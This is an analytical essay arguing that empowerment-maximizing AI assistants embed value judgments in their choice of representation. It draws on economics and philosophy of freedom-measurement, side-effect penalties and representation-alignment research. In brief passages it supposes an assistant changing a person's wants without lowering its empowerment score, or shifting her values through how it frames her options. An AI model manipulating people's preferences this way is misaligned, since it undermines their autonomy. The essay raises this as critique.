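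The researchers could calculate the errors only because they knew the true state of the game, which was a list of the positions of the agent and the boxes. That list was the standard for which sentences the embedding should treat as the same. No such list exists for Ada's flat, and the reason for training an embedding was to avoid having to write one.

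## Whether choosing a representation is a value judgment

The designers of the systems described so far arrived at their representations in different ways. Du and colleagues chose the person's position, Myers and colleagues trained an embedding, and Ellis and colleagues used the text of a program. None of them set out to decide what matters in people's lives. The argument that they did so anyway has four premises:

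1. Every empowerment calculation uses some partition of the possible results into outcomes.
2. Two partitions can disagree about which action helps the same person most.
3. The definition of empowerment does not select a usable partition.
4. A partition suits a person to the extent that it separates results whose differences matter to that person.

If all four are true, an assistant that maximizes empowerment acts on a judgment about what matters to the person, even if no one has stated it.

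Empowerment is defined by the mutual information between actions and their results, so calculating it requires a partition that determines which results count as different. Designers who try to avoid choosing a partition still use one. For example, counting every distinct camera image as a separate result uses the finest partition the camera allows, and assuming a noise level for a continuous quantity has much the same effect as choosing a bin size.

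Ada's hall and lamp panel showed that partitions can disagree. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that a family with a new child can travel to fewer places on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that stops families from having children. Myers and colleagues present this as a risk of maximizing empowerment in general, but the size of the loss depends on the partition. An assistant that counts holiday destinations will record a large loss, but it may record a gain if it also counts the things people can do only as parents.

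The definition of empowerment gives little help in choosing a representation. The finest partition always scores at least as high as any other, and it can give every situation the same score. An engineer can add a rule, such as "use the simplest description that predicts well", but that rule is not part of the definition and must be justified separately.

Most of the dispute is about whether a suitable partition has to reflect what matters to the person. A value judgment here means a claim about what matters to someone, such as "Ada cares more about getting to her kitchen than about setting six lamps separately," which Ada could confirm or deny. A designer might leave out the lamps without believing this claim, perhaps because there were no lamp sensors. But the assistant will still act as if the claim were true, and its choice will suit Ada only if the claim is roughly true.

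Du and colleagues chose the weight on their empowerment bonus by trying several values. A designer who chose a representation this way, by building several assistants and keeping the best, would still need a score to compare them. In a landing game, the obvious score is successful landings, which are the player's goal.

### A guarantee for the average person

Myers and colleagues prove what they believe is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and giving people what they want. A *reward function* assigns each state a number that measures how much a person wants to be in it. The assistant doesn't know this function, so their theorem uses a *reward prior*, a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have. The prior can also represent a population of people who want different things.

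The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-run reward the person can expect after taking it. With $\beta = 2$, an action worth 0.5 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. With $\beta$ near zero, the person acts almost at random.
- The reward prior is uniform over the states. Each person has the same total weight to divide among them, and every division is equally likely.
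- Some combination of behaviour by the person and the assistant gives every state a probability above zero.

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting for less, and let $J$ be the average reward that people drawn from the prior obtain, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the calculation gives enough weight to the distant future, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e} J, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

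With $\beta = 4$, an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34, and 1 nat guarantees at least 0.68. Quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum. The actual average may already be well above that minimum, so an assistant could raise the minimum while lowering the average reward people get.

The first step of the proof is that people's actions can't reveal more about their later states than about their reward functions. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because where people end up in the long run depends on what they want. The second step is that a Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal much about their reward function only if choosing well brings a large reward. High effective empowerment therefore requires a high average reward.

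The published uniform prior also subtracts a constant from every reward, which conflicts with an average between 0 and 1. The examples below leave the constant out because subtracting it doesn't change which states a person prefers.

The guarantee concerns an average, so it does not ensure anything for a particular person. The average uses a prior that treats every state as equally likely to matter, and the designer's description determines what counts as a separate state. Myers and colleagues note that their argument also works with other priors if it includes a correction term that favours states people are more likely to want. To use that term, a designer has to know which states those are.

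### The garden gnome

Suppose a description contains only two states, "house" and "garden". Under the uniform prior, each gets an expected half of a person's weight.

Now the designer notices that a garden gnome can stand by the pond or by the gate, and splits the "garden" state in two. This makes three states, each with an expected third of the weight, so the garden as a whole gets two thirds. With 99 possible places for the gnome, the garden would get 99%, even though nobody has learned anything about how much people like gardens.

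The split can change what an assistant should do. Suppose Ada is out in the street, and her assistant can unlock either the front door or the garden gate. She will then go in and settle in whichever reachable state she likes best. With two states, either choice gives an average reward of one half. With three states, and a gnome that Ada can move, the door gives one third and the gate gives one half, because in the garden she can put the gnome where she prefers it, so the assistant should unlock the gate. If she can't move the gnome, each choice gives one third and they tie again. Likewise, the gate gives her 1 bit of empowerment if she can move the gnome and 0 bits if she can't, while the door always gives 0 bits.

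The theorem applies to both descriptions, but it averages over a different population in each. People place half their weight on the garden on average under the first description, and they place two thirds on it under the second. A designer could restore the balance with a prior in which each gnome position counts for half as much as the house. To justify that prior, the designer would have to know that the gnome's two positions are versions of one thing people care about rather than two.

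The difficulty is much older than empowerment and also affects the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule's best-known problem is that the probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. If someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, "red or not red" gives red a probability of one half, while "red, blue or some other colour" gives it one third. The problem can be solved for a die, because its six faces are physically alike, which is a reason to list six possibilities. A house and two positions of a gnome are not alike in any way that would make each equally likely to matter to someone.

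### Letting the person's senses decide

Klyubin and colleagues avoided an arbitrary list of outcomes by counting only what an agent's own sensors can tell apart. An assistant could use Ada's senses in the same way, counting two outcomes as different if she can perceive the difference. Researchers could measure which outcomes she can tell apart without asking what she values, and this method would sensibly leave out anything too small for her to see.

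But people notice many differences they don't care about and miss some they do care about. Ada can see every ridge in a tray of sand, but she can't smell carbon monoxide or see whether a letter she posted has arrived. A longer horizon would help with the gas, since she would eventually feel ill. It wouldn't help if a stranger were secretly reading her messages, because she might never find out, though she would probably mind.

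A more promising version divides up situations the way people do. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) reviews psychological research on how people split a stream of events into parts. People tend to agree on the boundaries, in some cases even across cultures, and going from indoors to outdoors is a typical one. But language also affects where people place them. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when the direction of motion changed, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. An assistant that copied these divisions could credit a French speaker with more outcomes than a German speaker for the same walk through a house.

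The way people divide up their options can also fail to match what they care about. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. He sorts the windows into single-pane and double-pane, although he knows that a visible coating does more to protect birds. An assistant that used his categories would treat a coated and an uncoated double-pane window as the same outcome.

Another of Aronowitz's characters, Masha, grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. An assistant that copied this partition would protect a choice between two categories whose significance she has rejected. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and in a sense still holds her old values. If so, the designer would have to decide which side of her ambivalence the assistant should serve.

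### Looking for natural categories

Perhaps a good enough model of the world would supply the right partition. A litre of air contains a huge number of molecules, yet temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of how the air will affect anything else. The researcher John Wentworth calls such summaries *natural abstractions*, and he expects many different learning systems to discover them. If rooms, doors and lamps are natural abstractions too, an AI system could learn them from the structure of the world, without relying on a designer's values.

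In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed building AI around the empowerment of humans. He set aside some worries about how to define empowerment, arguing that powerful AI systems would probably have to overcome them anyway. The online essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* takes him to mean that a system could develop a sound notion of its own empowerment and then apply it to people.

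Useful categories can emerge without anyone choosing them. Bastankhah and colleagues found that agents maximizing their empowerment learn to ignore features irrelevant to control. People also widely agree about event boundaries, which suggests that some divisions are obvious to most people. This may be enough to rule out very odd partitions, such as one that groups "in the kitchen on a Monday" with "in the hall on a Tuesday".

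A good model of the flat isn't enough to decide between Ada's two jobs. It would contain many natural categories, including rooms, lamps, the pattern of lit lamps, the number of lit lamps and whether the flat is dark, and someone would still have to choose which of them to count. The assistant hands over the panel if it counts rooms and lamp patterns, but clears the hall if it counts rooms and darkness.

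Ada is also part of the world, so a good enough model of the world would predict that she would miss her bedroom door more than her third lamp. An assistant could use that prediction to pick a partition, perhaps a very good one, but it would then hold beliefs about what Ada wants and would no longer be goal-agnostic.

The essay casts doubt on whether empowerment itself is a natural category. It argues that people ordinarily think of empowerment as if a person's wants had no causes. An accurate model includes those causes, such as the hormone that an empty stomach releases. The more accurate the model, the harder it is to distinguish helping people get what they want from changing what they want. A commenter replies that the parts of any general intelligence must avoid overwriting one another's goals, so a natural concept of non-manipulation probably exists, but admits that the argument doesn't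 show what that concept is. The formula for empowerment measures only what a person's actions can bring about, so an assistant could change Ada's wants without changing her score.

### Other methods need a description too

Any program that plans needs some description of the world, whether or not it uses empowerment, but methods differ in how much that description determines what the program does.

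*Reward learning* estimates a reward function from a person's choices. A common version describes each state by a list of features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and gives each feature a weight:

$$r(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

If Ada chooses a garden with the gnome by the pond as often as the same garden with the gnome by the gate, the estimated weight on the gnome's position falls towards zero. Extra data can therefore correct for a description that is too detailed, but no amount of data can give weight to a feature that the description omits.

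*Relative reachability* is a penalty for side effects. A robot earns reward for a task and loses some of it when its actions make states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

$$\text{penalty}(s) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(\rho(s', x) - \rho(s, x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\rho(s, x)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $s$ to $x$, from 0 for "never" to 1 for "at once". The penalty counts only losses, so the robot gains nothing by supplying gadgets. But every state has equal weight, so the penalty again depends on whether the states record the gnome's position. Suppose each state is either fully reachable or unreachable. With three states, gluing the gnome to its spot by the pond removes one of them, for a penalty of one third, the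 same as for bricking up the house. With only "house" and "garden", there is no penalty for gluing the gnome, and the penalty for bricking up the house is one half.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a list of $n$ auxiliary goals. It compares how well the robot could pursue each goal after an action $a$ with how well it could pursue the goal after doing nothing:

$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \text{nothing}) \big|$$

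If the goals are "be in the house" and "be in the garden", the gnome's position gets no weight, even though the description includes it. If the designer instead draws random goals over all three states, its position counts again.

| Method | What the description settles | Can a recorded difference get no weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | What could matter | Yes, if the person's choices show indifference |
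| Attainable utility preservation | What the auxiliary goals can refer to | Yes, if no auxiliary goal depends on it |
| Relative reachability | Which losses count and each state's share | Not with equal shares, if the robot can affect it |
| Empowerment | Which outcomes count, each as one | Only if it carries no information about the person's actions |

In reward learning, the description limits what can matter, and the person's behaviour then determines how much each thing does matter. Empowerment has no second step like this. Once the description includes the gnome and Ada can move it, its positions count in full, however little she cares about them. Effective empowerment is a partial exception, since a gnome she never moves adds nothing, but the gnome would still count if she moved it idly.

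### A weaker judgment than a full set of goals

Defenders of empowerment can accept all this and reply that choosing a partition takes far less knowledge than writing a reward function. Six possible results can be grouped into outcomes in 203 ways, but they can be ranked from best to worst, without ties, in 720 ways. Ten results have 115,975 groupings and 3,628,800 rankings. A reward function contains more information than a ranking because it also specifies how much better one result is than another.

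People who disagree about what is best can also share a partition. Someone who loves the house and someone who loves the garden can both use one that separates the two. A partition that keeps all six results separate serves people with any of the 720 possible rankings. A designer who knows only that one distinction is vital, such as whether Ada can call for help, can rule out the 52 partitions that erase it without knowing her other preferences. This is an advantage over having to guess her goals.

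Yet a partition involves two judgments that a strict ranking doesn't. Merging two outcomes treats the difference between them as worthless, and separating six treats each as equally worth keeping. If Ada can bring about all six, losing any one reduces her empowerment by $\log_2(6/5)$, or about 0.26 bits, whether it is a call for help or a lamp setting. Economists have looked for axioms that would justify this equal treatment. A designer could instead give each outcome its own weight, but would then have to specify more about what people want.

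How much knowledge a choice requires is also a poor guide to how much depends on it. Whether to record the lamps is a yes-or-no decision, and it determines whether Ada can leave her room.

### Whether the values or the partition come first

If designers could derive the partition from values that they had already stated, it would add no judgment of its own. Aronowitz shows how this could work for a robot that has to escape from hedge mazes. The designer fixes the reward and the range of mazes, then compares possible descriptions with a measure that she takes from Ho and colleagues:

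$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

VOR stands for "value of representation". $U(\pi_c)$ is the robot's expected reward from the best plan it can make with description $c$, and $C(c)$ is a penalty for the computation that description requires. A robot that walks the maze may need only a floor plan. One that trims the hedges also needs their height, and one that clears obstacles needs their weight.

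The same calculation would work for Ada's flat if someone knew her reward function. Suppose she cares only about which room she is in, so plans made with either the full description or the room-only description are worth 10. If using the full description subtracts 3 from a plan's value and using the room-only description subtracts 1, the designer should choose the room-only description, by 9 to 7. If Ada also cares about the lamps, and a plan that ignores them is worth only 6, the designer should choose the full description, by 7 to 5.

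Working backwards from a description to preferences is much harder. Anyone who knows that a careful designer chose the room-only description can infer that lamps probably matter little to Ada, but can't infer which room she prefers, because all 24 strict rankings of the four rooms fit that description. Aronowitz makes the more general point that many combinations of rewards and expectations can make the same description optimal, so a description only narrows down the possible rewards.

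The maze robot's partition therefore only reflects values its designer wrote down elsewhere. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has no record of the person's reward function, so its designer can't run this calculation. Information about what matters has to enter through the partition itself, or through whatever produced it.

Aronowitz argues that something similar is true of people. Their ways of dividing up possibilities come partly from language, culture and past commitments, and preserve values that their current rewards don't contain. She concludes that these divisions are part of what people value, not just a sign of it. She applies her argument only to humans and other agents with limited computing power, not to ideal agents. In the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for instance, the desirability of an act stays the same however one divides the possibilities, because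 the theory calculates the value of a coarse option from the values of finer ones. Empowerment can change with the division, even when computing power is unlimited.

Aronowitz's account also allows the way someone represents the world to influence what they value. Zaid starts out with no interest in birds but picks up his brother's way of sorting the world by what affects them. Aronowitz holds that this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, although she isn't sure that others will find this intuitive. If Aronowitz is right, an assistant that presents Ada's options under its own headings might gradually affect what Ada values.

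Leaving out Ada's bedroom door was an error only because she cares about being able to close it. If she had never cared, the same omission would have been good design. A defender of empowerment could still say that the designer who forgot the door made a descriptive error rather than a value judgment, just as Hamza, on the view that Aronowitz rejects, values birds fully and merely describes his windows badly. That may be a fair account of what the designer was thinking.

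## Whether options can be counted without judging their worth

Long before anyone built an assistant around empowerment, economists and philosophers argued over how to count a person's options, to make sense of claims such as "people in this country are freer than people in that one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* lists difficulties including how to individuate options (decide what counts as one), count them and weight them. The best-known theorem in the field deals with counting and weighting, and takes the individuated options as given.

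### Three axioms that lead to a plain count

Economists call the set of options open to a person a *menu* or *opportunity set*. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus by how much freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither has someone who can travel only by bus.
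- A menu with two different options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, or whether they tie.

Together these leave only one possible ranking. Compare the menu of train, bicycle and taxi with the menu of bus, bicycle and taxi. By the first axiom, "train" alone ties with "bus" alone. By the third, they still tie after both gain the bicycle, and again after both gain the taxi. Anyone can turn a menu into any other menu of the same size by swapping one option at a time, so all menus of the same size tie. By the second axiom, "train and bus" beats "train". Adding the bicycle to both preserves that order, so three options beat two, and so on upwards. If $|A|$ is the number of options in menu $A$, and $\succsim$ means "offers at least as much freedom as", then

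$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

Pattanaik and Xu called counting options a "naive" principle, but they proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must adopt it.

In the simplest case, a deterministic world with a horizon of one step, a person's menu is the set of outcomes they can reach. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it ranks menus in the same order as a plain count.

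An option in the theorem then corresponds to one group of a partition, and the theorem applies only once the partition exists. Ryan (2012) also takes a finite set of options as given in *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides on such rankings. The theorem gives a reason to count all groups equally but doesn't show how to form them, so it is compatible with every premise of the argument in the previous section.

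### Traffic lights, bad options and buses

Eleven years earlier, the philosopher Charles Taylor had argued against measuring freedom by counting in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979). He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Only some people in London practised a religion in public, while nearly everyone who drove there had to stop at red lights several times a day. By the number of acts restricted, Albania might have been the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because religion matters far more to people than driving without interruption. He concluded that even someone who defines freedom as the absence of external obstacles has to judge how significant the obstructed activities are.

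He thought that being free also requires some understanding of oneself, because people can be mistaken about which of their own purposes matter, for instance when fear or spite drives them. In his terms, freedom is an "exercise concept", which concerns how people direct their lives, and not only an "opportunity concept", which concerns the possibilities open to them. This claim is more controversial, and the traffic-light example doesn't depend on it, since someone can agree that a ban on religion is worse than a red light and still trust people to know what matters to them.

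The economist Amartya Sen criticized the axioms by comparing two people. One has to choose among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome, and the other among three she considers good, excellent and superb. If freedom is measured by counting options, both have the same amount, which Sen found hard to believe. His objection applies to the first axiom. If being able to take only a gruesome option offers less freedom than being able to take only a superb one, that axiom is false and the proof fails.

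A defender of counting can answer that Sen conflates how much choice a person has with how good her options are. The person with three bad options may have just as much choice as someone with three good ones, and still be worse off. But then somebody who wants to help her can't rely on the amount of freedom alone, because it would be the same in both cases.

A standard example from the economics of travel shows a separate difficulty with the third axiom. "Red bus" alone ties with "train" alone. Now a blue bus starts to run on the same route as the red one. By the third axiom, "red bus and blue bus" must tie with "train and blue bus", yet the first menu hardly offers a choice. Merging the two buses into one option before applying the axioms solves the problem and keeps all three axioms, but someone has to decide that colour makes no difference. Colour would matter if, for example, the traveller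 were boycotting the company that owned the red buses.

### Carter's physical count

The political philosopher Ian Carter has given the most developed defence of counting options without weighting them. In *A measure of freedom*, Carter (1999) argues that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning it is valuable apart from the value of being free to do any particular thing. A person can have good reason to want an extra £100 without knowing what to spend it on. Similarly, someone who can't predict what she will want next year has a reason to keep options open, including some she doesn't value now.

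Carter argues that a measure that weights each option by its worth fails to account for the value freedom has apart from the worth of particular options. He therefore does not consider it a defect if a measure gives three bad options the same score as three good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the related question of whether a weighted measure of overall freedom adds anything to the claim that people should have the specific freedoms that are valuable.

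The argument from ignorance about the future is strongest when the future is hard to predict, and weaker for options we can safely predict nobody will want. Anyone who counts those options equally too would need to hold that having a choice is good in itself, whatever the choice is between.

To count options without judging them, Carter distinguishes actions by where and when they happen. Raising an arm to greet a friend and raising it to hail a taxi can be the same movement under two descriptions, and a physical count includes that movement once. He also counts combinations of actions that a person can physically carry out together, rather than single actions. Someone who can park on the grass in the morning or not, and visit a friend in the afternoon or not, has four combinations available. If parking on the grass means being detained by the police until evening, only three remain. The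 law makes neither action impossible by itself, but it still reduces the person's freedom.

Carter's side can answer the traffic-light example by counting combinations of activities. If a person can either do or not do each of ten activities in a given month, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Suppose one of the activities is worship. If worship leads to prison, and prison rules out the other nine activities, the 512 combinations that include worship shrink to one, leaving 513 in total. A red light that delays a driver by a minute might rule out only one combination, leaving 1,023. A purely physical count could therefore rank Albania well below Britain, although nobody has shown that it does for the real countries.

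This reply has a weakness because the loss comes from the prison sentence and has nothing to do with religion. If the state imprisoned people for whistling instead, the count would also fall to 513. Taylor could fairly say the two laws are not equally bad for freedom.

Movement is continuous, so the method has to partition space and time into cells before it can count positions, and someone has to choose the size of the cells. For many comparisons the size does not matter. Suppose one person can walk anywhere in an empty field of 10,000 square metres and another anywhere in a village of 5,000. With cells of one square metre, they have 10,000 and 5,000 positions. With cells a hundredth of that size, they have a million and 500,000. The field has twice as many positions either way, and the comparison doesn't require judging what fields and villages are worth.

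But the village also has doors, tools and books that its resident can move, and each movable object multiplies the number of combinations. This helps the physical count agree with common sense, and Carter claims the two agree more closely than one might expect. Movable objects do not always help, since a yard with 1,000 loose stones allows about as many arrangements as a library with 1,000 books of the same size and weight.

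A critique called *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* makes this argument. Those who weight options and those who only count them both accept that a more varied set offers more freedom, other things being equal. But variety seems to depend on how significantly the options differ, and significance is a matter of value. Carter denies that this defeats his theory. A physical count rewards some kinds of variety, since a bus and a train on different lines lead to more places than two buses on one line. However, two prayer books from different religions may differ very little as physical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the relevance of variety as a particularly important line of research and cites attempts to address it as recent as 2025.

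Carter's work shows that options can be counted without judging the worth of each one. He still uses a partition, and he takes the rule for drawing it from a theory of action and of freedom's value, because the idea of counting doesn't supply one. He denies that a good partition for measuring someone's freedom has to separate the results whose differences matter to that person. His position is coherent, but anyone who adopts it to help a particular person has to accept that her books and her gravel may count the same.

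### Weighing attributes instead of counting options

The buses suggest that options differ by degrees. Pattanaik and Xu took a small step toward measuring this in 2000. They started from judgments about which options are similar, sorted each menu into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and used the smallest possible number of groups as the measure of variety. Two buses then make one group, and a bus and a train make two.

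A complete set of similarity judgments may still not determine a single way to group the options. A city bus resembles a long-distance coach, and the coach resembles a train, but the city bus may not resemble the train. We could then group the coach with the bus and leave the train on its own, or group the coach with the train and leave the bus on its own. Both ways produce two groups, so the measure is the same, but there is no fact about which group the coach belongs to.

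Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, dropped the groups. They describe each option by its attributes, give every attribute a weight, and define the diversity of a set as the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has:

$$v(S) = \sum_{f \,\in\, F(S)} \lambda_f$$

Here $F(S)$ is the set of attributes found in $S$, and $\lambda_f$ is the weight of attribute $f$. Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. Suppose "bus" and "train" have a weight of 1 each, "red" and "blue" have a weight of 0.1 each, and the train has no recorded colour. A red bus and a blue bus together score 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The red bus and the train score 1 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1. The blue bus adds 1.1 for someone with no other transport, but only 0.1 for someone who already has the red bus.

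Plain counting is the special case of this formula in which each option has a single attribute, with a weight of 1, that no other option shares. Counting therefore makes the substantive assumption that no two options are at all similar. In a later handbook chapter, *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe make the same criticism of entropy-based measures, including Shannon entropy. These measures treat any two things as either identical or completely different, and the need to choose a partition makes their results considerably arbitrary.

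It might seem simpler to ask how different each pair of options is and add up the answers. The handbook chapter contains an example in which this fails. Its objects are strings of four zeros and ones, which can stand for journeys with or without four features:

| Journey | Quick | Step-free | Cheap | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
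| D | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Any two journeys among A, B, C and D differ in exactly two features, and so do any two among A, B, C and E. A measure based only on differences between pairs must therefore give the two menus the same score. But the menu with E contains no step-free journey, which is decisive for a traveller who uses a wheelchair. The attribute formula reflects this difference, provided that "step-free" is on the list and has a weight.

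Finding the weights is the hard part. With $n$ options there are $2^n - 1$ possible attributes, one for every group of options that might have something in common. Ten options allow 1,023. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by admitting only attributes that fit a pattern. If the options differ in how heavy they are, for example, "weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" may count but "weighs an odd number of grams" may not.

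They also prove that a full set of diversity scores determines the weights uniquely. If someone gives each bus a score of 1.1 and the pair 1.2, the attributes the buses share must have a total weight of 1.1 + 1.1 − 1.2 = 1. A person's judgments about menus can therefore reveal which attributes she considers relevant, even if she has never listed them.

This method still requires a judgment of worth. If each colour had a weight of 1.5, the two buses would score 4 and the red bus with the train only 3.5. A careless list of attributes can also do the same damage as a careless partition. Twelve buses in twelve colours, at 0.1 per colour, score 2.2 and beat the red bus and the train. Nehring and Puppe describe $\lambda_f$ as the value of having the attribute, and they refer readers to an argument by Stefan Baumgärtner that nobody can measure the diversity of species without first making value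 judgments. Every premise in the previous section's argument holds in their model. Unlike a partition, the model puts the judgment into numbers that other people can read and dispute.

### Menus for someone whose tastes may change

In 1979, the economist David Kreps asked why anyone would want a larger menu. A person who knows exactly what she will choose needs only that option. If she doesn't yet know what she will want, she has a reason to prefer flexibility, and the strength of that reason depends on what she might come to want.

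In Kreps's model she picks a menu now, discovers her taste later, and then chooses the best option on the menu. The value of menu $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} U_s(x)$$

where $s$ runs over her possible future tastes and $U_s(x)$ is how much she would value option $x$ under taste $s$, already adjusted for how likely that taste is.

Suppose a traveller thinks she is equally likely to be in a hurry or short of money tomorrow. If she is in a hurry, she will value the train at 10 and either bus at 4. If she is short of money, she will value the train at 2 and either bus at 8. On average, the red bus alone is worth 6, and so is the train alone. Having both buses is still worth 6, because the second bus adds nothing in either case. Having the red bus and the train is worth 9, because she can take whichever suits her.

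The table compares four rules on the same menus. The row for similar options assumes that the buses resemble each other and that neither resembles the train.

| Rule | Red bus | Red bus and blue bus | Red bus and train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest number of groups of similar options | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total weight of attributes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Average value of the best option | 6 | 6 | 9 |

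In this example Kreps's rule breaks the third axiom of Pattanaik and Xu. The red bus and the train tie when each is the only option, but adding the blue bus to both menus leaves the red bus menu at 6 and raises the train menu to 9. The rule also matches Sen's judgment of the three bad options, which are worth little under any taste.

Kreps started from a person's ranking of menus, without assuming that anyone could list her possible tastes in advance. He proved that, for a finite number of options, the formula fits whenever the ranking meets a few conditions. The ranking must be complete and consistent. A menu must never rank below a smaller menu it contains. And if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains it must also bring none. For example, someone who gains nothing from the blue bus when she has the red one should also gain nothing from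 it when she has the red one and the train.

The ranking shows which distinctions between options matter, but not how likely each taste is, because doubling a taste's probability and halving its intensity gives the same numbers. If two options have the same value under every possible taste, an assessor can merge them without changing the value of any menu. The partition therefore follows from the tastes, as the premise about suitable partitions suggests, so Kreps doesn't deny any of the premises either.

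Kreps's model is also closer to the attribute model than it looks. If a person has one possible taste for each attribute, and under that taste cares only whether the attribute is present, Kreps's formula becomes Nehring and Puppe's. Nehring and Puppe note that their framework can be interpreted in terms of option value.

Some people think Kreps's account leaves something out, because a menu has value in his model only through what the person might choose from it. Sen's best-known counterexample is fasting. Someone who fasts and someone who starves because there is no food may eat equally little, but only the first has turned food down. If a person is certain to fast whatever her mood, having food available adds nothing to the menu's value in Kreps's model, but Sen thinks it still affects her freedom.

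### Whether to write down a list

Some philosophers would give up on measuring overall freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls held that freedom is not valuable as such, and that demands for equal freedom are really about whether people have an adequate list of particular liberties. They can accept that options can be counted neutrally and still deny that anyone has a reason to increase the count.

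The same question has divided the two best-known defenders of the *capability approach*, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are actually able to do and be. Sen developed the approach in economics, and Martha Nussbaum developed her own philosophical version. Both reject a plain count of options. Nussbaum published a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play, and control over one's political and material environment, but Sen has always declined to endorse a fixed list.

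Nussbaum's main reason is that praising freedom in general gives no guidance. Some freedoms are trivial, some are harmful, and some conflict with others, as when employers' freedom to harass their staff conflicts with the staff's freedom to work in peace. A government can't use a theory of justice to decide what to guarantee unless the theory specifies which freedoms matter. She also worries about people who have adapted to deprivation. A woman who was never allowed to go to school may not list education among the things she wants, so a method that relied on her stated wishes would leave it out.

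Nussbaum sets a minimum level for each item and does not allow trade-offs below it, so no number of extra ways to play can make up for a lack of medical care. Her list therefore differs from all the sums above, in which enough of one thing can outweigh the loss of another. She tries to limit the risk of paternalism by wording the items broadly, leaving the details to each country and treating the list as open to revision. She also asks governments to secure each capability but leave people free not to use it.

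Sen objects to a single list that a theorist draws up for all purposes without public discussion, not to lists as such. The right list depends on its use, since a study of extreme poverty needs different items from a study of disability in a rich country. It also depends on circumstances, because the skills and technologies people need to take part in society change. And he thinks public argument helps people find out what they value, so settling the list beforehand would cut that process short.

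Nussbaum's list protects people whom public discussion may ignore or who have learned to expect little, while Sen's refusal protects people from an expert who has misjudged their lives. Neither denies that choosing which options count is a judgment about what matters to people, but they disagree about who should make it and how long it should stand. In practice, their positions can be close. Sen helped design the United Nations' Human Development Index, which covers only health, education and income. He accepted such a short list because the index had a limited purpose and had to rely on data that most countries could provide.

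## Ways of letting people decide which differences count

Nussbaum and Sen disagreed about who should choose which options matter. The designer of an assistant faces the same question on a smaller scale, and can let the people the assistant will serve answer part of it. The designer could ask them which situations are alike, weigh the goals they might have, count the goals they can attain, or count only the outcomes they already bring about.

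### Asking which situations are alike

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a robot's representation must reflect what people care about, as well as work for the task. For example, a robot carrying a mug of coffee might take account of how efficiently it moves, or of which way up the mug is. The paper says that current methods often learn representations that don't match people's own. Because people are the final judges of a robot's performance, it argues that researchers should treat a good match as a goal in its own right.

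One way to find out which differences count for people is to ask them. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) show a person three trajectories, which are records of a robot's behaviour over time, and ask which two are most similar. The robot learns an embedding from the answers, then uses it to learn reward functions for different people and tasks.

*What Matters to You?* (2023) gives a definition of a good match for robots that see through a camera. Take an embedding $\phi$, a distance $d$ and three image sequences $o_i$, $o_j$ and $o_k$. The embedding places $o_i$ closer to $o_j$ than to $o_k$ when

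$$d(\phi(o_i), \phi(o_j)) < d(\phi(o_i), \phi(o_k))$$

The list of all triplets for which this holds characterizes the embedding. A robot's representation matches a person's to the extent that their lists agree. Nobody can inspect the person's internal representation, but each answer they give reveals a small part of their list.

People can answer these questions without saying what they prefer. Someone who loves the kitchen and someone who loves the bedroom can both say that two evenings in the kitchen are more alike than an evening in each room, so their answers can shape a representation that serves both of them.

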